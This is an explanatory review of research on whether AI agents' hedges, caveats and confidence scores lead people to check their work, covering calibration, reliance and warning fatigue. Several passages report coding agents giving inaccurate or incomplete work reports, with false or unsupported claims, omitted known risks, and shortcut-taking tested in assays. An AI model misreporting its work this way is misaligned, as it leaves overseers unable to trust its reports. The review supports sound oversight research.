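# Do an AI agent's expressions of uncertainty change how people check its work?

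## How agents express doubt and what counts as checking

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run commands and return a change to a software project. Research agents search, read and return a document. The person who set the task has seldom watched every step, so they rely heavily on the handover, when the agent presents the finished work with a summary. These summaries often contain expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), gave the usual rationale that the agent reports its doubts and any failing tests so that users can decide how to proceed. OpenAI also told users to review all of the code themselves.

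Most controlled experiments on whether stated doubt makes people check work more closely use tasks simpler than an agent's, such as answering questions with a chatbot, completing short pieces of code or supervising older kinds of automation. Applying their results to agents requires some care.

### The forms of expressed doubt

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. Half an hour later, the agent returns a change to 14 files and a short summary. The summary includes the sentences "I think the duplicates come from the retry timer, but I'm not certain" and "I did not run the integration tests" (tests of whether the parts of a program work together), and it ends with "Confidence: 85%".

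The sentence about the retry timer is a hedge, wording that states doubt about a claim. It points the developer to one place in the work but doesn't show how likely the claim is to be wrong. The line about the tests is a caveat, a stated limit on the work. A caveat can be true even when the change has no faults, but it is useful because it identifies missing evidence that the developer can get. The 85% is a confidence flag, which is a visible mark, colour or number showing how sure the system is of an output or part of it. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long chatbot answers, sorts such expressions by medium, into numbers, graphics and words.

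A single confidence score can be ambiguous. A score of 85% could be the probability that the whole change works, or the probability that a typical file is correct. In the second case, if errors in different files are independent, the chance that all 14 files are right is 0.85 to the power of 14, or about 10%. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single score merges doubts with different causes, such as an ambiguous request or conflicting evidence, so it can mark an output as risky without showing why or what would fix it.

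Agents sometimes express doubt before the handover by asking a clarifying question, such as "Should a refund also cancel the order?" This is doubt about what the user wants rather than about the code. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two by having agents produce two numbers at each step. One is confidence in the action, and the other rates the request from 0 (the goal fixes every detail) to 1 (critical details are missing). Agents can also ask questions instead of hedging. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. Some models asked for clarification much more often than others, but nearly all the requests named the piece in question, and generic hedging stayed under 1% for every model.

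An approval prompt asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. A rule about the type of action usually triggers the prompt, so it can appear even when the model has no doubt about the command. A message such as "I'm not sure this table is unused; may I delete it?" both expresses doubt and asks permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of why Claude Code stops. Claude classified 500,000 completed turns and attributed 35% of the stops to offering a choice between approaches, 13% to clarifying a vague request and 11% to seeking approval or confirmation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code put to them, so a combined count of approvals would misrepresent both.

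The absence of hedges or caveats in an agent's reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 37 coding tasks and then asked a language model questions about the state of each task. The model scored 92.7% when it had the full record of the work and 52.0% when it had only the agent's reports. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of 30 successful repairs, even though the last stage of each session called for an assessment of remaining risks. In one case, the agent had worked out that a password change could make a site return a server error for some users, but its progress reports did not convey this. Because the readers were models, not people, the figures show how much information the reports held, and a hurried developer might take in less.

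Summaries can also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real developer sessions with the records behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran a narrower test of fourteen agent configurations in small repositories that each offered a tempting shortcut, but most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. These results are compatible because false claims of completion can be rare on small staged tasks while long reports on messy work still contain a sentence or two that the record does not support.

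### Trust, reliance and verification

Researchers often use "trust" for everything a person might do with such a summary, which causes confusion. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, follows the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to further her aims even though she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Reliance is an act, so the developer who merges the 14-file change relies on it, whatever she feels about the agent. Verification, or checking, means looking at evidence beyond the agent's own word, for example by reading the changed code, running a test or opening a source.

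People's attitudes toward a source don't always match how they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) credited their human instructors with more authority than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because turning to an instructor had social drawbacks. Trust may also be only loosely related to checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found a correlation of .01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them. The 95% interval, from −.15 to .17, is consistent with a weak link, and the survey measured trust and checking with only one statement each. Still, the result makes it risky to infer from a drop in trust that people did any checking.

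The payment example shows that checking an agent's work and relying on it are separate things. Suppose the developer reads "I'm not certain", dislikes the 85% and discards the change without opening a file. She has rejected the work without checking it, and it may have been correct. Now suppose she takes the caveat seriously, runs the integration tests and merges when they all pass. If no test covers a customer who presses the payment button twice, she can check conscientiously and still miss the double charge. She could also accept the change without checking it, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself.

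Asking the agent "are you sure?" is a borderline case of checking. It can produce useful information. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents correctly answered 93.6% of direct questions about their own work. But the person still has to take the agent's word for the answer, whereas they can inspect a test log or a link. Codex was built to attach such logs to its summaries. In conversations, chatbots mention evidence far more often than they provide something a person can inspect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. References to research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and a written web address in 1.33%.

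### Four outcomes, and what discrimination means

Accepting an agent's wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting its correct output is underreliance. A person's discrimination is the rate at which they accept correct output minus the rate at which they accept wrong output. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

Suppose an agent hands over 100 changes, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. The table compares how a developer might treat them with no hedges, with the same hedge on every change, and with hedges that prompt checks that can catch some of the errors.

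| Condition | Correct changes accepted (of 70) | Wrong changes accepted (of 30) | Discrimination | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 56 (80%) | 12 (40%) | 40 points | 74 |
| Same hedge on every change | 42 (60%) | 6 (20%) | 40 points | 66 |
| Hedges that lead to useful checks | 56 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 60 points | 80 |

The uniform hedge halves overreliance, from 12 wrong changes accepted to 6, but it lowers the acceptance rates for good and bad changes alike by 20 points. The developer is more cautious but no better at telling good changes from bad. An experiment that reported only overreliance would still count this as a success. She avoids six bad merges by discarding fourteen more good changes, which is sensible if a bad merge does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as discarding a good change. That is probably true for software that charges customers.

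People can be poor at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to misleading headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The paper used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people told correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they accepted advice in general. It concluded that they distinguished the two poorly and accepted too little advice overall. These were one-shot judgments with a single right answer, which is very different from reviewing 14 files.

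An average acceptance rate can hide changes in how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Without any uncertainty display, people agreed with 82.7% of correct answers and 51.7% of wrong ones, a gap of 31 points. With one overall uncertainty score per answer, they agreed with 76.6% and 55.1%, a gap of 21.5 points. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. But overall agreement barely moved, from 67.4% to 65.7%, so those averages alone would not show that the gap might have narrowed.

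### Calibration and the power to separate right from wrong

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. If it gives 85% confidence to each of 100 changes and 85 of them work, its scores are calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose which changes to inspect because the 15 bad ones have the same score as the rest. Conversely, an agent that gives 99% to every correct change and 95% to every wrong one is badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but anyone who noticed the pattern could separate them perfectly.

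Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to sort correct outputs from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (the area under the curve, or AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but the usual rescaling keeps them in the same order, so it does not help anyone find the errors. Improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model's design or training.

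How well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUC, can matter more than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers model a person who follows the AI only when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely than the person to be right. By their formula, a person who is right 70% of the time, paired with an AI that is right 75% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.55, reaches about 75%, hardly more than the AI alone. With an AI that is right only 70% of the time but has an AUC of 0.80, the same person reaches about 79%. The calculation assumes the person knows exactly how often the AI is right at each confidence level, which nobody reviewing code does. Their experiment, in which 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most numerous, nonetheless confirmed that people can end up with better answers when they use a less accurate AI with more informative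 confidence.

Someone who never checks an agent's work relies mainly on its expressions of doubt to tell which outputs are wrong. A person who checks can identify errors more accurately than the agent does, and needs its flags mainly to decide where to start. How well the flags help with this depends on flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

### How researchers measure checking

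No instrument records checking itself. Researchers record traces of it, and each kind of trace misses something.

Clicks and searches are the most common signs of checking in question-answering experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues logged whether people opened the links in an answer or used a built-in search panel. A click shows that someone opened a page, not that they read or understood it, and such logs miss searches made on a phone. Records of ordinary chats contain even less. Biswas and Lin point out that theirs include neither source clicks nor browsing outside the conversation, so a user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on counts as having simply accepted it. They use "checking" to mean a user asking the assistant for evidence or confirmation.

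The time someone spends reviewing a change is easy to record but hard to interpret. Ten minutes may mean careful reading or a break, and an expert can find a flaw in seconds. In software work, running tests comes closer to real verification, but a count of test runs leaves out developers who check by reading the code, and a passing test covers only the behaviour its author thought of. If the agent wrote the test, the code and the test may contain the same misunderstanding. Edits to the agent's work show that somebody engaged with it, but counting edits leaves out every check that found nothing to fix and includes changes made purely for taste.

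People can report checks that no log records, but their reports depend on memory and self-image. In Pyae's survey, 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, but nobody compared this figure with their behaviour. One participant in the medical study described verifying answers carefully by web search and being highly confident in the results, but got half of the answers right. A person's confidence in their own checking also doesn't show how varied it was. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found almost no relation between the confidence of scientists who program with AI in evaluating its output and the number of checking strategies they reported (r = .05).

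Many experiments record only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and noted that neither rate shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. The rates also don't show how people reached their decisions. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices or crowd workers, who have less at stake and fewer ways to check than a developer responsible for a payment system.

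### Three views

One view is that stated doubt makes people more careful, so the developer who sees "I'm not certain" reads the retry code. Another is that people stop responding to such statements after seeing many that had no consequence, so the developer doesn't read the hedge in the fiftieth summary. A third is that stated doubt changes how much people accept without making them check, so the developer merges less often but knows no more about the code.

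## The view that stated doubt makes people more careful

A developer reviewing an agent's change to 14 files can't give every line the same attention, so she takes cues from how sure the agent's summary sounds. Some people therefore expect stated doubt to make her more careful. They argue that fluent text sounds confident even when the work is wrong, but that the model often has some usable signal of where it may be wrong. In their view, if the agent wrote "I'm not certain about the retry timer", she would check the timer closely and move quickly through the rest.

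Researchers have good evidence that people notice stated doubt and lower their opinion of an answer because of it, but much less evidence that they then check the answer.

### Plain answers pass for confident ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how often language models from 2023 expressed doubt and how people responded to it. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With a simple prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any wording about certainty. When the prompt asked for such wording, most models tended to sound sure, and 47% of the answers they expressed with certainty were wrong.

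The researchers then showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. People could rely on Marvin or say they would look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An agent's summary consists mostly of plain statements, so if this result carries over, people will read "Fixed the duplicate charge" as a confident claim.

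The experiment's design gave tone as much influence as possible. Participants never saw Marvin's answer and were unlikely to know the right one, so they had little to go on except the opening words. They could also choose to look the answer up by pressing a button, without having to do the looking up themselves. The 90% therefore measures how people interpret a hedge, not what they do when acting on it takes ten minutes.

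People seem to learn quickly to use accurate hedges, but a few confident errors make them worse at it. Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. In one group, Marvin sounded sure only when right and hedged only when wrong. After about 20 rounds, these people relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In another group, Marvin gave five confident but wrong answers within the first 20 rounds. These people made the right choice in 86% of the rounds where Marvin's wording was accurate, compared with 97% overall in the first group. They also relied somewhat more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

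Zhou and colleagues traced the models' confident tone partly to training. Developers often train a model against a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. An open-source reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, but it would teach a model not to hedge. Developers have since replaced all nine models, so the 5% figure describes only older models. The finding about how people read plain statements depends less on the model.

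### Model confidence and readers' estimates

Hedging can help only if the model's own confidence is a useful guide to whether its answers are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with the confidence readers took from the text. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and did not show participants these numbers.

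The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them. They also tended to think the answers were more accurate than they were.

The researchers next varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". For one model, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and the stated confidence. People had more confidence in longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and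 0.57 for the barest). In a long handover, the text that follows an opening hedge may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated honest wording by keeping only the estimates people made when the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and separated right answers from wrong ones better, than those made with the ordinary explanations. No participant used a system whose wording was consistently honest. Someone who did might do better still, if they learned as quickly as Marvin's players.

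Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched subset. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing better which answers to doubt did not help the participants, because they had no better answers to give. A developer is in a better position because she can run a test.

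A model's hedges also may not express its own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. The same hedge often went with different levels of confidence on different tasks. The order of a model's hedges, from more to less sure, was fairly consistent across tasks, but for most models much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. So a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but probably not much from whether it wrote "possibly" or "I think".

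Even if an agent expressed its uncertainty perfectly, people would check a lot of correct work. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the usual AUC for how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions. In an example from the paper, a model that withholds its doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also withholds more than half of its correct ones.

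### Hedges in a medical search task

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to an AI's hedges when they can check its answers. The researchers recruited 404 crowd workers in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. 114 of them worked without AI. The others saw answers, usually with links to sources, that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's responses and attributed to a fictional search engine. Everyone could use any other resource.

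The AI was right on four of the eight questions. One group saw no hedges. A second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk for each statistically significant difference from the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

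| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Reported searching the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
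| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine. The rise in accuracy is the experiment's best evidence that hedges made people more careful, because general distrust could not have produced it. Someone who rejected hedged answers indiscriminately would have rejected as many right ones as wrong ones and been no more accurate. To become more accurate, people had to use something besides the hedge, such as their own knowledge, a closer reading of the answer or an outside source.

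However, the extra care did not go mainly to the hedged answers. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, a difference that was not significant. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. The frequent hedges may have made people more alert throughout the session, or this group may have been better at the task by chance. Either way, the result doesn't show that people directed their attention to the doubtful items, as the developer is supposed to do with the retry timer.

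In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people working without AI. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of people who got the question right from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. The gap between how often people agreed with right answers and how often they agreed with wrong ones was about 36 points without a hedge and 41 with one. In the impersonal group, the gap grew from about 28 points to 31. These gains are modest, and people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that carried a hedge.

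The people without AI did at least as well as any other group, and they were faster. This result has more to do with the AI's accuracy than with hedging, since an assistant that is wrong half the time is little help on yes-or-no questions. A developer whose agent is usually right would lose more by rejecting its work.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges, but not impersonal ones, had significant effects on agreement, confidence in the AI and accuracy. This isn't enough to conclude that agents should hedge in the first person. When the two kinds were compared directly, the only significant difference was in people's willingness to depend on the system in future, which was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

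The impersonal wording even appears to have a larger effect when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, they agreed with 79.5% and 73.4%, and the drop was not significant. The experiment is a reason for designers to test their wording, but it doesn't establish that one form works better.

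People may still interpret the two forms differently. When the researchers asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources (51.5% against 41.3%). Although none of these experiments tested this, the developer might take "I'm not certain the retry timer is the cause" as a reason to doubt the agent, and so the other 13 files, but take "It's unclear whether the retry timer is the cause" as a reason to doubt only the diagnosis.

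Some participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human. Someone who interprets a hedge that way has little reason to check anything. Only five of the 186 people who saw hedges explicitly described them as encouragement to check.

The effect of a hedge also depends partly on how confident the system usually sounds. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a similar trivia game with several AI systems. They relied significantly less on moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's" when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. This favours rare hedges, since "I believe this is fixed" should stand out more from an agent that normally writes "This is fixed". Like the Marvin experiments, though, the game recorded only whether people chose to rely on the system or look the answer up later.

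### Did anyone check?

The medical experiment is the only one so far that gave people a real chance to check and recorded whether they took it. Its results depend on which record of checking one uses.

The click logs show no effect. The three groups with AI answers opened links at similar rates, between 30.6% and 34.9% of the time before statistical adjustment. Within the first-person group, the estimated click rate was lower on hedged answers (9.9%) than on unhedged ones (14.3%), but the difference was not significant. Opening links seems to have been mostly a personal habit. According to the appendix to *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 50 of the 94 people in the impersonal group never clicked a link, and 17 clicked at least one in every task. Only the other 27 clicked in some tasks but not in others, as one would expect of people who respond to hedges.

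People's reports of their searches are more encouraging. The first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. The difference in the impersonal group was smaller and not significant, but that group spent longer on hedged answers (2.23 minutes) than on unhedged ones (1.84 minutes). In written comments, 13 people said the system's uncertainty had led them to search, and 11 said it had led them to use the links.

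Kim and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of these searches, which may be inaccurate. Participants said they had based their answers on reading the linked sources about twice as often as they had clicked a link. Some may have counted reading the link titles, as one participant described doing. Exaggeration alone could explain the extra searches only if people exaggerated more about hedged answers. That is possible, because a hedge makes it obvious that they should have checked. But the longer times are consistent with the reports, so hedges probably did prompt some additional searches.

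A small pilot found a much larger effect on clicks. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave quiz questions to six people, who could press a button to see each answer's source. They opened 70% of the sources when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it did not. After opening a source, they accepted 57.8% of the answers when the source supported the answer and 16.1% when it was unrelated. These results match the view's prediction that doubt leads people to check and that checking leads to better decisions.

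Six people is far too few to settle the matter, and checking took only one click. The published averages also imply that participants accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only about 62% of those with a supporting source they hadn't opened. This is odd, because people who haven't opened a source should have little way of knowing whether it supports the answer. The experiment is worth repeating with more participants before anyone relies on the 70% figure.

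In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that uncertainty cues motivate people to verify what agents tell them. They report positive effects on user experience from an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. Their abstract compares two ways of verifying. People who checked through the agent's own explanations, which is a weak form of verification, reported less trust and reliance than people who checked sources, but found the process more seamless. The abstract mentions no group that saw answers without cues, so these findings don't establish that the cues caused the checking.

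None of these tasks closely resembles reviewing an agent's work. A hedge on a yes-or-no answer applies to the whole answer, and a quick search may settle it. The developer has one hedge among many claims about 14 files, and checking it may require her to reproduce a double charge. But she has better tools than a crowd worker and more to lose, so she may respond more strongly than the medical participants did. The hedges that Kim, Steyvers, Sohn and their colleagues tested were also vague, mostly amounting to "I'm not sure". A caveat such as "I did not run the integration tests" specifies the missing check and may be easier to act on.

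## The view that repeated warnings are ignored

In most of the hedging experiments described so far, people judged between eight and 50 answers in one sitting. A developer who uses a coding agent every day may read that many summaries in a week and find that most of the hedges in them point to no real problem. Some people therefore expect her to stop noticing them. She might read "I'm not certain about the retry timer" carefully in her first week and skip a similar sentence in her tenth.

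Researchers have strong evidence that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. But almost all of it comes from web browsers, phones, alarms and permission requests, and none of these signals indicated how sure an agent was of its own work. People often call this declining response warning fatigue, but it can have several causes, each with a different remedy. Someone may ignore a warning because it looks familiar (habituation), because earlier ones were wrong (the false-alarm effect) or because they are busy (workload).

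### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. According to a standard theory, the brain builds a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. When they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely, without deciding to. This can happen even if the warning is right every time, and the response partly recovers after a break from the warnings.

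Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer warnings, and *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports a sharp drop in visual processing as early as the second exposure. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, the participants viewed 260 images in a scanner, including 20 warnings that they saw four times in the same form and 20 that changed colour, moved or gained a symbol. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

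The researchers also tested whether people act differently when their attention fades. For three weeks, 102 students used an Android app store the researchers had built. Each weekday, they installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, and before each installation the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps. The students saw about five warnings a day, and a little over a third of these listed a forbidden permission.

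At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, compared with 76% for those whose warning kept changing in appearance. In a statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7% when its appearance stayed the same. At that rate, about 70 warnings lower the odds from about 8 to 1 to nearly even. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although this estimate is imprecise.

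The gap between the two groups is good evidence of habituation, since the warnings differed only in how they looked. The fall from 87% to 76% among students with changing warnings could have another cause. The researchers had made sure that all the apps were safe, so students who broke the rule may have learned that doing so caused no harm.

People can even be habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 online workers to sort pictures. Some saw a security message after the first picture, while others first dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. One message, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like those notices. About 25% of people who saw it after the first picture accepted it, compared with about 46% of those who had dismissed the notices. The researchers found a smaller and less certain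 rise for a request to install a browser add-on, which also resembled the notices. They found no rise for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain this. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and they took about as long to respond to it after 14 notices as they did at the start. However, the four security messages differed in content as well as appearance, so appearance may not explain the whole difference. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. Habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and making the warnings look distinct or having people respond to them in a different way reduced the effect.

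If text works the same way, the sentences around a hedge matter. In an agent's summary, "I'm not certain" usually has the same typeface and tone as a dozen routine sentences about renamed functions and updated comments. A developer who has learned to skim those sentences may skim the hedge too, even if the agent rarely hedges.

### False alarms

People who have experienced false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and the standard early work on it is the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). Drawing partly on Breznitz, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that warnings about hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time. People who respond this way have correctly learned that the alarm is often wrong, so changing its colour might get their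 attention again but wouldn't give them a reason to believe it.

An alarm's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real. Flag precision is the same measure for an agent's flags. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how an alarm's positive predictive value affects people's responses. In the study, 138 students did a demanding hand-eye task and were interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly half the alarms when half were real. The others tended to answer all of them or none.

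Matching is usually a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are real. A person who responds to every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time, but one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 30% of an agent's hedged claims were wrong, a developer who treated hedges this way would check about 30% of them and miss about 70% of the errors the agent had flagged.

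An alarm's precision depends on how often things go wrong as well as on how well the alarm detects problems. If an agent hedges 90% of its wrong claims and 10% of its correct ones, and 5% of its claims are wrong, then in 1,000 claims it will hedge 45 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. This means 32% of its hedged claims are wrong. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of its claims but hedges at the same rates, it will hedge 9 wrong claims and 99 correct ones, and precision falls to about 8%. As an agent becomes more reliable, its users therefore have more reason to ignore its hedges, unless it also gets better at choosing which claims to hedge.

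Standing disclaimers, such as the line under many chatbots' text boxes warning that AI can make mistakes, are an extreme case. The disclaimer accompanies every answer, so its precision equals the chatbot's error rate, and it doesn't help users choose which answers to check. It also appears in the same place with the same wording, so users are likely to become habituated to it. It may still be useful to a new user who doesn't know that chatbots make errors.

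Similarly, doctors in many hospitals override most of the drug-safety alerts they see in prescribing software. An override can be the right decision, because many of these alerts concern risks that don't matter for the particular patient.

People seem to ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether an alarm is real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments in which 256 people dealt with alarms alongside other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group. When people couldn't check the alarms and at most half were real, most people left many unanswered. They did this far less when they could check an alarm against other data, even if checking took more effort. The developer can run a test or read the retry code, so she may be less prone to the cry-wolf effect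 than someone who can't check.

It is unclear what share of an agent's hedges would need to flag real problems for people to keep responding to them. In an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues summarise, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but much more slowly when only 25% were. The 39% figure is not a general threshold, because whether an alarm is worth answering depends on how much effort a response takes and how much harm a missed problem would do.

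Outside the laboratory, false alarms don't always make people indifferent. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk Beliefs* reports a survey about weather emergencies. Respondents strongly wanted warnings, and their answers did not fit the idea that false alarms make a danger seem less serious. A storm that misses a town may still remind people that storms are dangerous, but a developer gets no similar reminder from checking the retry timer and finding nothing wrong.

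### Workload

A person can believe a warning and still fail to act on it, even the first time she sees it, because she is doing something else. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), an announcement from Brigham Young University, describes research with Google Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of users disregarded security messages that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading a file. The researchers attributed this to dual-task interference, the difficulty people have in doing even two simple tasks at once. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that people's responses to alarms they could check depended on how much other work they had.

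Approval prompts often interrupt people in this way. A handover usually comes at a better moment, because the agent has stopped and the developer has to decide what to do with the result. But if she started another task while she waited, or is supervising several agents, she may read the summary while thinking about other work. Then having fewer tasks at once may help her more than better wording would.

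### Browser warnings in everyday use

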